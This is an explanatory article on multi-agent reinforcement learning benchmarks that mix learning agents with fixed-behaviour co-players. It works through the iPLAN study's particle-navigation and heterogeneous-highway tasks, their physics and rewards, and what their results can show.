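# Benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning that mix learned agents with agents of fixed behaviour

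## What a mixed-population environment is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers compare its methods on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with agreed scoring. In most cooperative benchmarks, one learning method trains every agent. In a mixed-population benchmark, the method trains only some of the agents and cannot change how the others behave. Some of these other agents follow hand-written rules or move at random, and others run a previously trained neural network whose weights no longer change.

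Many practical settings have mixed populations. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that trains all its cars with one algorithm and then must send them onto roads shared with another company's cars. The paper calls an agent *controlled* if the learning algorithm produces its policy, and *uncontrolled* otherwise. Melting Pot, a suite of social tasks, makes the same division but calls the two groups the focal and background populations.

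### Agents, returns and games

At each time step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many tasks discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* that the agent does not know in advance which actions are good and has to find a policy with a high expected return by trial and error.

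The usual model for one agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

A stochastic game, or Markov game, extends the Markov decision process to several agents. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), only two things change: the single action and the single reward each become a list with one entry per agent. Every agent still sees the full state. Cooperative benchmarks mostly use a related model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which the whole team receives one shared reward and each agent sees only its own partial view. Because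 a single view may hide something important, a policy generally maps the agent's whole history of observations and actions to its next action (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*).

### How a fixed co-player becomes part of the environment

Take one controlled agent and one co-player, the general word for any other agent in the environment, whether teammate, opponent or neither. Let a be the controlled agent's action and b the co-player's, and suppose that the co-player follows a fixed policy π(b | s), the probability that it chooses b in state s. The next state depends on both actions, but the controlled agent chooses only a. Averaging over what the co-player might do gives

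$$P_\pi(s' \mid s, a) \;=\; \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The probability of reaching s′ is averaged over the co-player's possible actions, with each action weighted by how often the co-player takes it. The reward function is averaged in the same way. With several co-players, the average covers all combinations of their actions, weighted by the product of their policies. The result is an ordinary single-agent Markov decision process, and Garrido-Merchán states that this reduction is exact. The optimal policy of this process is the *best response*, the policy that earns the highest return with those particular co-players.

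Suppose two robots, a learner and its co-player, meet at a narrow doorway, where each can go or wait. The learner gets a reward of 1 if it goes while the co-player waits, −1 if both go and collide, and 0 if it waits. If the co-player waits 80% of the time, going is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the learner's best response is to go. If the co-player waits only 10% of the time, going is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the best response is to wait. The doorway, the robots and the rewards are the same in both cases, but the co-player's behaviour makes them different environments for the learner.

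The right-hand side of the formula stays fixed while the controlled agent learns, so the left-hand side does too. The problem is therefore stationary, and any single-agent learning method can be applied to it with whatever guarantees that method has. If the co-player is also learning, π changes between episodes and so does P_π, and the proof that Q-learning (a standard single-agent method) converges no longer holds. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) already gives non-learning opponents as a case in which single-agent algorithms suffice.

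A co-player that remembers earlier moves can still be treated as part of the environment if its memory is included in the state. The controlled agent usually cannot see that memory, so its problem is partially observable. The problem is also partially observable when a benchmark draws a different co-player for each episode, because the controlled agent can only infer the co-player's identity from behaviour. When a method controls several agents, only the uncontrolled ones can be treated as part of the environment. The controlled agents still have to adapt to one another, since their behaviour keeps changing during training.

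A new co-player changes π in the formula and so, in general, creates a new environment. Training with one co-player therefore doesn't guarantee good performance with another, and a policy's return depends on which co-player it is paired with. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from a two-player zero-sum game. A fixed policy for the first player scores 6.71 against a particular fixed opponent, although no policy can guarantee the first player more than 4.74 against a best-responding opponent. The surplus of about 2 comes from the fixed opponent's weakness, which can't be inferred from the score alone.

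### Kinds of uncontrolled agent

An agent with fixed behaviour has a policy that does not change, but its actions can still depend on what other agents do. For example, a scripted driver might brake whenever another car cuts in. The kinds of uncontrolled agent differ mainly in what their next action can depend on.

| Kind | What its next action depends on | Reacts within an episode? | Changes between episodes? |
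|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed odds | No | No |
| Replayed | The moment in the recording | No | No |
| Scripted | What it observes, through hand-written rules | Where a rule covers the case | No |
| Frozen | What it observes, often with memory, through a trained network | Yes | No |
| Human | What the person observes, remembers and expects | Yes | Usually |

A random agent can block a path or cause a collision, but it cannot yield, retaliate or settle into a convention. A good score alongside one shows that the learner can steer around a moving hazard. Replayed agents repeat the recorded movements of real people or vehicles, so they look far more natural. However, they do not react when the controlled agent departs from what the original participant did, so a replayed car can brake for a vehicle that is no longer there or drive into one that was not there in the recording.

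Scripted agents respond only as their rules allow, and anyone can read those rules in the code. This makes results easy to interpret, but a learner can find a gap in the rules and exploit it. A frozen agent produces an action for every input, but it learned to act sensibly only in the kinds of situation that arose in its own training, and an unfamiliar partner may lead it into other kinds.

People adapt between episodes, which breaks the assumption behind the formula. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) had 20 members of a board game club play a card game with two different bots, alternating which bot came first so that practice would not favour either. Few benchmarks can keep people available, and some use substitutes. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on unfamiliar teammates, includes policies that its makers derived from records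 of human play. One way to derive such a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what the person did in each situation. The resulting agent has human habits but, unlike a person, cannot change them.

### Differences of body and differences of behaviour

Agents in the same environment may differ in what they can do or in how they behave. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, call a team physically heterogeneous if at least one member differs from the others in hardware or physical constraints, such as sensors, actuators or limits on motion. They call it behaviourally heterogeneous if at least one member would act differently given the same input. For example, two identical drones differ only in behaviour if one surveys a site from afar while the other inspects details.

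*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents more finely, by differences in what they observe, how their own state changes, how they affect the environment, their objectives and their policies. A sluggish agent differs from a nimble one in how its own state changes, while a bulky agent differs from a slim one partly in how it obstructs other agents. The coarser scheme counts both differences as physical.

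In the formula above, a co-player's body enters through P and its behaviour through π. The controlled agent observes only their combined effect, so a benchmark that gives a co-player a larger body and a new policy at the same time cannot show which of the two caused a drop in return. When agents learn, their behaviour tends to change with their bodies. In the experiments of *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), the learned difference in behaviour between agents grew in proportion to the fixed physical difference between them. A scripted agent's policy does not change with its body unless someone rewrites the script.

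### How the controlled agents learn

Three arrangements recur, and they can overlap. In *independent learning*, each agent runs a single-agent method and treats all other agents as part of the environment. IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) is the common example. Each agent adjusts its policy in small, bounded steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates what to expect using only that agent's own observations. IPPO thus relies on folding the other agents into the environment, as shown above, which is exact for fixed co-players but only approximate for other learners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) describes the other agents, from an IPPO learner's perspective, as part of a non-stationary environment.

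*Centralised training with decentralised execution* lets a method use information during training that the agents will lack afterwards, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) keeps IPPO's separate policies but trains them with a critic that uses this extra information. QMIX learns an estimate of the value of each agent's actions and combines these into one estimate for the team. Training corrects the team estimate, while each agent chooses its actions using its own estimate.

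*Parameter sharing* means that several agents run copies of one network. It speeds up training but, as Bettini and colleagues point out, makes the agents' policies identical. A common remedy is to give each agent its own index number as input, so that one network can produce different roles.

### Training together, meeting as strangers

*Self-play* is training in which the same method controls all the agents. It lets them settle on conventions that agents outside the group do not share. Hu and colleagues illustrate this in their other-play study with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and both earn a point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon agree on a lever and score 1 every time, but two agents from separate training runs match only about one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, agents that have not trained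 together do best to pull that one, because it is the only lever they can both single out. Self-play never leads to that choice, because agents that train together score more by agreeing on any of the other nine.

*Cross-play* is the corresponding test, in which agents that trained separately play together. Agents can score much lower in cross-play than with their training partners. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, agents that the same researchers trained with a self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

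Two research problems grew out of this difficulty. In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. The teammates may be of any origin, and the agent may learn about them during the interaction. *Zero-shot coordination*, as originally defined, is narrower. The designers may agree beforehand on a learning rule, but each must run it independently. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) specifies that they are not allowed to agree on details such as random seeds. The agents' policies are fixed before they meet, and each agent may assume that its partner was built for such a meeting. Later papers often use "zero-shot coordination" loosely for any encounter with an unfamiliar partner.

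### Three claims that a score may support

Researchers often use benchmark results as evidence that an agent "generalises" to other agents, which can mean three things. The agent may do well with the co-players it met in training, with new co-players from the same source (for instance, agents from the same training procedure with a different random seed), or with co-players of a new kind, produced in some other way. Only the last two involve *held-out* co-players, those absent from training.

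The other-play study reports how one self-play Hanabi bot scored with three kinds of partner. The bot averaged 23.99 points with its training partner, 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, and 9.15 with people. The people knew the game but were not experts, so weaker play on their side may explain part of the last drop. It cannot explain the whole drop, because the same people averaged 15.75 with a bot trained for unfamiliar partners, and both bots played the same set of shuffled decks.

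Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, use the terms intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm cross-play for the second and third claims. They argue that testing within one method doesn't show how agents perform with partners from other methods, and that any selection of other methods may be unrepresentative. Their Hanabi results also show that partners from a different method are not always harder to play with. Agents that they trained with VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, scored an average of 7.70 with other VDN agents and 9.97 with agents from two other methods.

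Resemblance seems to matter more. Across 900 pairings, Yu and colleagues measured how often the test partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner. This figure's correlation with the cross-play score ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the method. "The same source" can also be defined narrowly or broadly. SAD agents that differed only in seed averaged 14.12 together in this study, while those in the earlier study, which also differed in network design, averaged 2.52. The two teams' training set-ups were not identical, but a gap that large suggests that the breadth of the source matters a good deal.

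Whether a test partner is a "new kind" therefore depends on which partners the agent met in training. LeRoy and Kolb trained one agent among partners that used three learning algorithms, one of them DQN, and tested it with a frozen partner that had learned by DDQN. DDQN was absent from training, but it is a close variant of DQN. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, separate the kinds more clearly by training with partners produced by reinforcement learning and testing with hand-written ones. A good score on that test would support the third claim for scripted partners like theirs, but not for people, who would be another kind of partner.

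## Non-Cooperative Navigation: body size, acceleration and one random agent

In Non-Cooperative Navigation, three learning agents of different size and acceleration try to reach landmarks on a plane without colliding. A harder version adds a fourth agent that moves at random. *iPLAN* (Wu, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task to test a method by which agents infer one another's intentions, alongside a larger test in simulated motorway traffic. The harder version is close to the simplest possible mixed population, because it has only one uncontrolled agent, whose movements do not depend on its surroundings. The task is also small enough for simple arithmetic to show how much size, acceleration and the random agent can matter, and how much there is for an agent to infer.

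### The particle world and its physics

Wu and colleagues adapted the task from Cooperative Navigation, one of nine scenarios in OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*. The environment simulates a flat world in which disc-shaped agents move and collide. OpenAI has since archived the code. According to the Farama Foundation's *MPE* documentation, the maintained version contains the same environments with several minor fixes.

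In each step a moving agent either idles or pushes itself up, down, left or right. The environment then takes a quarter off the agent's velocity (damping), adds the effect of the push and moves the agent:

$$v_{t+1} = (1 - 0.25)\,v_t + 0.1\,F_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\,v_{t+1}.$$

Here p is the position, v is the velocity and 0.1 is the length of a time step. Without collisions, the force F equals the agent's acceleration value in the chosen direction, or zero if the agent idles. The acceleration value is 5.0 by default, but a scenario can set it separately for each agent.

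The sizes in the code are radii, since two agents collide when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their sizes. Overlapping agents push each other apart with equal and opposite forces of about 100 times the depth of the overlap. An overlap of 0.01 produces a force of 1, as strong as the push of an agent whose acceleration is 1. All agents have the same mass, so a large agent is no harder to push aside than a small one.

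The code also distinguishes "policy agents", which receive their actions from outside the environment, from "scripted agents", which get theirs from a function inside it. Only policy agents receive observations and rewards. None of the nine scenarios includes a scripted agent, but the distinction makes it easy to add one, and a random agent needs only a very short script.

### Bodies, rewards and two levels of difficulty

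Wu and colleagues defined four types of agent and used one of each.

| Agent | What chooses its actions | Size | Acceleration | In the easy scenario? | In the hard scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The learning method | 0.08 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiny | The learning method | 0.06 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Bulky | The learning method | 0.10 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Random | A fixed random policy | 0.08 | 1.0 | No | Yes |

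In the easy scenario, the agents differ physically, but all of them are controlled. The hard scenario adds one uncontrolled agent, which has the same body as the Normal agent but behaves differently.

Agents and landmarks start at random positions in a square two units wide, and an episode lasts 50 steps. Each agent observes the identifier, position and velocity of every agent and landmark, but not size or acceleration.

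At each step, an agent loses points equal to its distance from the nearest landmark. Two agents that collide lose 5 points each. An agent gains 10 points if it is less than 0.1 from any landmark. If all controlled agents reach and stay within that range without conflict, each gains 100 points. Agents have no assigned landmarks, and an agent's nearest landmark can change as it moves.

In OpenAI's Cooperative Navigation, the agents share one reward, which falls as the distance from each *landmark* to its nearest agent grows. An unoccupied landmark therefore lowers the reward, and the agents have to spread out. Wu and colleagues instead measured the distance from each *agent* to its nearest landmark, so an unoccupied landmark doesn't lower the reward as long as every agent is close to another landmark.

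### How the tag task uses differences of body

Agents in the particle world already differed in size, acceleration and top speed in OpenAI's tag task, where three pursuers chase one evader around two large obstacles. Each pursuer has a size of 0.075, an acceleration of 3.0 and a speed limit of 1.0, while the evader has a size of 0.05, an acceleration of 4.0 and a speed limit of 1.3. When a pursuer touches the evader, the pursuers gain 10 points and the evader loses 10.

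In pursuit, the evader covers 0.13 units per step at full speed and a pursuer covers 0.10, so a single pursuer cannot catch it by chasing it in open space, and the pursuers do better by cutting off its escape. In navigation, no agent chases another, so a slower agent only arrives later.

The maintained version of tag also sets difficulty by changing an agent's body. According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* documentation, the evader has 50%, then 75%, then 100% of its full speed and acceleration in successive stages of training, so its speed limit rises from 0.65 to 0.975 to 1.3. If the pursuers keep their limit of 1.0, they are faster than the evader in the first two stages and slower in the last, so the change in difficulty has an identifiable cause. Wu and colleagues made their task harder by adding an agent, without changing the bodies.

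### How iPLAN infers intentions

The tested method, iPLAN, extends IPPO. Each controlled agent still learns separately, with its own networks and no communication, but its policy also receives two inputs about every other agent.

The first input is an estimate of the other agent's "behavioural incentive", meaning its lasting style, such as aggressive or cautious driving. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, converts the other agent's recent states (the last five steps in this task) into eight numbers with no preset meaning. A second network predicts the other agent's next five states from these numbers and the recent history, and its prediction error trains both networks.

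The estimate changes gradually. If h is the recent history, E the first network and β̂ the estimate, then

$$\hat\beta_t = \eta\,E(h_t, \hat\beta_{t-1}) + (1-\eta)\,\hat\beta_{t-1},$$

where η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, for instance, one misleading observation moves the estimate only a tenth of the way towards the wrong value. Wu and colleagues call this *soft updating*. They compared it with *hard updating*, in which the agent replaces its estimate only at intervals, such as every ten steps, and holds it constant in between.

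The other input is an estimate of the "instant incentive", meaning how the other agent is currently reacting to its surroundings. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, combines the current observation with the behavioural estimates. A recurrent network then tracks the result over time and is trained to predict where the other agents will be over the next two steps.

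Removing one or both parts shows what each contributes. iPLAN-BM keeps only the behavioural estimate, iPLAN-GAT keeps only the instant estimate, and IPPO has neither.

### How differently the bodies move

The following three calculations do not come from the paper. They combine its sizes, accelerations and rewards with the physics of the original environment. OpenRL, a software library with its own copy of the particle code, uses the same time step and damping. However, Wu and colleagues warn on the PyPI page for their software, *iPLAN*, that their particle code differs from the original, and they do not list the changes. The main uncertainty is the strength of a push. If their code multiplied the accelerations in the table by the default of 5.0, rather than using them in place of that default, all the speeds and distances in the first two calculations would be five times as large.

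An agent that keeps pushing in one direction reaches its top speed when each push makes up for the damping. For an agent with acceleration *a*, this happens when v = 0.75v + 0.1a, so its top speed is v = 0.4a, which moves it 0.04a units per step. An agent starting from rest reaches 90% of its top speed within about eight steps.

| Agent | Top speed (units per step) | Steps to travel 1 unit from rest | Greatest distance in 50 steps |
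|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.044 | 26 | 2.07 |
| Normal | 0.040 | 28 | 1.88 |
| Bulky | 0.036 | 31 | 1.69 |

Tiny's top speed is 22% higher than Bulky's. Tiny reaches a landmark one unit away about five steps earlier, so speed can decide which of two agents at similar distances gets there first. A Normal agent barely has time to cross the world once in a 50-step episode, so heading for the wrong landmark leaves it little time to reach another.

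Knowing another agent's body type still adds little to an observer's predictions. Even at top speed, a Tiny and a Bulky agent move only 0.016 units further apart over the two steps that iPLAN's instant module predicts, a tenth of a Normal agent's diameter. The observer also sees every agent's current velocity, which already reflects most of the difference. Destinations are harder to predict than speeds, but positions and velocities help a good deal there too, because the reward encourages every controlled agent to move towards its nearest landmark.

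### How far the random agent drifts

A single push gives a Normal or Random agent a velocity of 0.1, which then shrinks by a quarter per step. Over the following steps it carries the agent 0.01 + 0.0075 + 0.0056 + … = 0.04 units in total. If the random agent chooses its five actions with equal probability, it idles a fifth of the time and makes about 40 pushes per episode in random directions. The pushes mostly cancel out. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of moves, which here gives 0.04 × √40 ≈ 0.25 units. The last few pushes have not taken full effect when the episode ends, and allowing for them lowers the figure to 0.24. (This is the root-mean-square distance. The median is about 0.20.)

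The random agent therefore typically ends the episode about one and a half body widths from where it began, unless another agent pushes it. A Normal agent with the same body can travel 1.88 units in that time. For the controlled agents, the random agent is close to a fixed obstacle, though it jitters by about 0.014 units per step, a third of its top speed.

The random agent is also an obstacle, but it seldom blocks a landmark. Bulky, the agent that needs the most room, can find a free spot within 0.1 of a landmark unless the random agent's centre is within 0.08 of that landmark. A circle of that radius covers 0.5% of the world, so even with three landmarks the random agent starts that close to one in only about 1.5% of episodes. More often it will be in a controlled agent's path, and that agent has to go round it.

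None of this requires an agent to infer intentions, because the random agent has none. Its past actions don't help predict its next one, so the best forecast is that it will continue at its current velocity, which every agent observes. In the formula for fixed co-players, π(b | s) equals one fifth for every action b in every state s, and averaging over it only adds noise to the movement of one body.

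The conclusion depends on the strength of a push. If pushes were five times as strong, the random agent would typically drift 1.2 units, more than half the width of the world, and the controlled agents would have to keep watching it. But its next action would be just as unpredictable, so they would gain nothing by trying to infer its intent from its history.

### How many agents fit at one landmark

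Intentions matter most when agents want the same place, which happens often. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the world closest to each of three landmarks, the probability that three randomly placed agents all start with different nearest landmarks is 6p₁p₂p₃. This is greatest when the shares are equal, at 6/27, or 22%. So in at least 78% of episodes, two or more of the three agents start with the same nearest landmark.

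The controlled agents do not necessarily have to go to different landmarks to resolve the conflict. To avoid touching, the centres of Normal and Tiny must be at least 0.14 apart, those of Tiny and Bulky 0.16, and those of Normal and Bulky 0.18. A triangle with these side lengths fits inside a circle of radius 0.094. The reward radius is 0.1, so all three controlled agents can stand around one landmark without touching, and each can collect the reward for being there. As Wu and colleagues describe the 100-point bonus, it requires every controlled agent to be near a landmark, but the landmarks do not have to be different.

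In the original task, two agents cannot share a landmark. Its code also counts a landmark as occupied when an agent comes within 0.1 of it, but the agents have a radius of 0.15, so their centres can never be closer than 0.30 and only one agent fits. Wu and colleagues made sharing possible by making the agents smaller and keeping the distance of 0.1. They also changed the reward to remove the penalty for leaving other landmarks empty.

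In practice, three agents would struggle to share a landmark, because the spare room is only 0.006 units and a single push moves a Normal agent 0.04. Two agents have more room, especially Normal and Tiny, which together need 0.14 of the available width of 0.20. An agent can therefore often stop beside another that is already at its landmark, which requires information about the other agent's position but not its destination. Information about the destination still helps during the approach, when two agents converge on the same spot and one has to slow down or turn aside. Wu and colleagues report only the total reward for this task, so their results do not show whether the trained agents spread out, shared landmarks or obstructed one another.

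### Results on the two levels

Wu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and plotted average reward per episode during training. Their full method did best in both scenarios and varied little between runs. Plain IPPO and iPLAN-GAT, the two versions without the behavioural estimate, varied more. QMIX and MAPPO, which both use centralised training, ended with negative rewards in both scenarios.

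The researchers argue that QMIX and MAPPO failed because the agents had no agreement about who goes where. Each agent has to observe the others and adjust, which they say favours decentralised methods. The size of the failure suggests a more basic problem. An agent that sits still 0.6 units from its nearest landmark for a whole episode scores −30, whereas reaching any landmark earns it 10. A negative average therefore means that the agents seldom reached landmarks, or lost in collisions what they gained there. IPPO did better without an inference module, so poor inference cannot be the main reason.

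The type of reward may be part of the explanation. In their traffic task, Wu and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO on the sum of all the agents' rewards and the decentralised methods on individual rewards. They describe only individual rewards for navigation, but if they used the same split there, the methods differed in what the agents learned to maximise as well as in how they were trained. An agent trained on a summed reward has more trouble telling which part of it came from its own actions.

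The comparison between iPLAN and IPPO is more informative, because both train each agent separately with the same basic algorithm. It suggests that iPLAN's additional modules help, but they may not do so by revealing intentions, since they also give the policy a memory of recent steps and more network parameters. The comparison also does not show that the benefit depends on uncontrolled agents, because iPLAN was already ahead of IPPO in the easy scenario, which has none.

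A further experiment shows how much the ranking depends on the updating method and the scenario. Wu and colleagues tested iPLAN-BM, the version with only the behavioural estimate, with hard instead of soft updating. This variant earned the highest reward in the easy scenario and the lowest in the hard one. The full method with soft updating came second in the easy scenario and first in the hard one.

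Wu and colleagues suggest that the hard-updating variant could not capture heterogeneity, since every agent in the easy scenario is controllable. A simpler explanation is that the random agent has no style, so anything the network infers from five steps of its movement is noise. Hard updating keeps that noise for several steps at a time and passes it to the policy, while soft updating averages much of it away. In the easy scenario the other agents behave consistently, and a policy may learn more easily from an estimate that changes less often. If this explanation is right, the hard scenario rewards a method for not drawing conclusions from the random agent's behaviour, which is useful but different from inferring intentions.

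Wu and colleagues also doubled the width of a layer in the behavioural module from 64 to 128. In the easy scenario, agents with the wider layer learned much faster during the first half of training and were ahead of the standard version by then, but they later declined and finished below it. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. With five seeds, and with rankings that change with the updating rule and the length of training, small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of differences between the methods. Wu and colleagues ran significance tests for their traffic task but report none for navigation.

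### What changes between easy and hard

Wu and colleagues describe the hard scenario as more heterogeneous than the easy one. The random agent adds both a new kind of behaviour and another body, which doubles the number of pairs that can collide from three to six and gives each controlled agent one more object to observe. A fall in reward from easy to hard could therefore come from the crowding, the larger observation or the randomness. Replacing the random agent with a motionless disc of the same size would have separated the effects of body and behaviour, though the drift calculation suggests that the disc and the random agent would have had similar effects.

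The number of landmarks may change too. Wu and colleagues describe the task as having n agents and n landmarks but do not say whether the random agent counts towards n. If it does, the hard scenario has four landmarks for three controlled agents, which would make a free landmark easier to find and partly offset the crowding.

Size and acceleration are confounded in both scenarios. The smallest agent always accelerates fastest and the largest slowest, so the results cannot show whether a method copes better with differences in size or in acceleration. Although the agents differ less in the easy scenario, neither scenario has three identical agents, so there is no baseline for measuring the effect of physical heterogeneity.

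The task has a more serious limitation as a test of coping with unfamiliar agents, because the same four agents appear in every episode of the hard scenario, in both training and evaluation. Each controlled agent has its own network, so Tiny's network only ever encounters one Normal, one Bulky and one Random agent. Observations include identifiers, and if these stay the same across episodes, a policy can learn which agent is the random one and recognise it without first watching how it moves.

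The other controlled agents are also familiar, because they learn in the same run and can develop conventions together, as agents do in self-play. A high score therefore shows that the method can train three agents to coordinate with one another and to avoid a fourth whose policy never changed. The task has no held-out co-player. Wu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their agents might meet strategies they did not encounter in training and perform worse as a result. To address this, they propose starting from a behaviour model trained on a wide range of recorded driving, which each agent could then adjust to the traffic around it.

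## Heterogeneous Highway: five learned cars among fifty scripted drivers

In Heterogeneous Highway, the second task in the iPLAN study, five learned cars share an eight-lane motorway with 50 scripted ones. Uncontrolled agents make up 91% of the population, compared with 25% in the harder navigation task. The scripted drivers react to the learned cars. They brake for a slow car and may change lane to pass it. Many other driving simulators use replayed traffic instead. The main difficulty setting in Heterogeneous Highway is the mix of driver types.

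### The road, the actions and the rewards

Wu and colleagues built the task on highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. According to Farama's *Highway* page, the standard version has four lanes, 50 other vehicles and one controlled car. Wu and colleagues doubled the number of lanes and added four controlled cars. All vehicles are the same size and start at random positions. Each episode lasts 90 steps.

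A controlled car observes at most 15 other vehicles, within 100 metres ahead or behind and 20 metres to either side. It receives each vehicle's identifier, position and velocity, but not its driver type. Its five actions are to move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Of the other 54 vehicles, 4 are learners, so a car that observes 15 vehicles sees about one learner on average.

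A car loses 1 point for a collision. At each step it gains up to 0.1 points for keeping to the right, and its reward for speed rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 0.4 at 30 m/s. A perfect episode would then score 90 × 0.5 = 45 points, but Wu and colleagues report averages as high as 56.5. Their totals therefore appear to include highway-env's default rescaling, which maps the worst step reward (−1) to 0 and the best (0.5) to 1.

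After rescaling, a car earns at least 0.67 points for each step without a collision. A car that drives at 20 m/s in the leftmost lane for the whole episode earns 60 points. A car at full speed in the rightmost lane must avoid a collision for 60 steps to earn as much, so the reward favours caution when fast driving is risky.

### How a scripted driver sets its speed

The scripted drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following the car in front. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) presented the model in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* and used it to reproduce the main kinds of congestion in data from German motorways. This is evidence that the model produces realistic traffic jams, but it doesn't show that each simulated driver reacts to an odd manoeuvre as a person would.

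The model calculates a driver's acceleration from its speed v, its distance s from the car in front and the speed Δv at which it is closing in:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here v₀ is the driver's target speed on an open road, and a and b are its comfortable acceleration and braking. The target distance s\* combines a standstill distance s₀, the distance the driver covers in a time gap T, and an allowance for closing in on a slower car. On an empty road the driver accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the actual distance shrinks relative to s\*, the last term in the brackets grows and the driver brakes.

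The settings that Wu and colleagues published give the following distances when both cars travel at 25 m/s, so that Δv is zero.

| Driver | Preferred speed (m/s) | Standstill distance s₀ (m) | Time gap T (s) | Wanted distance s\* at 25 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23–25 | 5 + l | 1.5 | 47.5 |
| Aggressive | 35–40 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| Conservative | 23–25 | 8 + l | 1.8 | 58.0 |

Here l is the length of a car, which is 5 metres in highway-env. s₀ includes a car length because the simulator measures from the centre of one car to the centre of the next. For a Normal driver the sum is 5 + 5 + 1.5 × 25 = 47.5 metres. The published s₀ for Aggressive drivers has no l. If the omission is a misprint, their sum is 35.5 metres. If the published figure is correct, an Aggressive driver joining a stationary queue would aim to stop with its centre half a metre from the centre of the car in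 front, and would hit that car.

The allowance for closing in matters when an Aggressive driver comes up behind a slower learned car. If the driver is doing 35 m/s and the learned car 20 m/s, the driver's desired gap is 0.5 + 42 + 35.7 ≈ 78 metres. If 35 m/s is also its preferred speed, it is braking at 6 m/s² by the time the distance falls to 78 metres. The learned car can therefore slow the traffic behind it, which it could not do if that traffic moved at random.

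A second rule, called MOBIL, governs lane changes. In Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, a driver considers changing lane once a second. It changes lane if doing so lets it accelerate by at least 0.2 m/s² more and does not force the car behind it in the new lane to brake harder than 2 m/s². Wu and colleagues list no lane-change settings, so we can't tell from their paper whether the three types also differ in how they change lanes.

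A learner can infer these drivers' types from how they drive, often easily. On an open road, one observation of velocity is enough to identify an Aggressive driver, because the other types prefer speeds at least 10 m/s lower. Normal and Conservative drivers have the same preferred speeds, so the learner has to use their spacing and braking to tell them apart. Past observations are most useful in congestion, where an Aggressive driver stuck behind a slow car travels no faster than anyone else.

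### Difficulty as a mix of drivers

In *mild* traffic, 80% of the scripted drivers are Normal, 10% Aggressive and 10% Conservative. In *chaotic* traffic the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, so the Aggressive and Conservative groups each grow from 5 drivers to 15. The number of vehicles, their size and the road stay the same, which makes this a cleaner change than the one in the navigation task, which adds an agent.

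Chaotic traffic is more varied, as Wu and colleagues intended. Calculated from the table, the average distance that drivers want at 25 m/s falls only from 47 to 46 metres, while its standard deviation rises from 6 to 11. But there are also three times as many Aggressive drivers, which raises the average preferred speed from about 25 to 28 m/s, so a fall in performance could come from the faster traffic rather than its variety.

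A population of only Aggressive drivers would be fast but uniform. Mavrogiannis, Chandra and Manocha (2020) ran this comparison in *B-GAP* with one learned car on a four-lane motorway, and Wu and colleagues adapted their driver types from that study. To create an aggressive driver, Mavrogiannis and colleagues started from random settings and repeatedly adjusted them until the driver reached a target score for aggressiveness, which they chose by rule of thumb.

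Mavrogiannis and colleagues tested their policy in traffic with seven different shares of aggressive drivers, from 0% to 100%, with the rest conservative. The learned car had fewer collisions when the other drivers were all of one type than when the types were mixed, which suggests that variety itself causes difficulty. However, a second policy, trained among the simulator's standard drivers, had relatively few collisions in aggressive traffic because it drove slowly and the aggressive cars sped away from it. The difficulty of a mix therefore depends partly on how the tested car drives.

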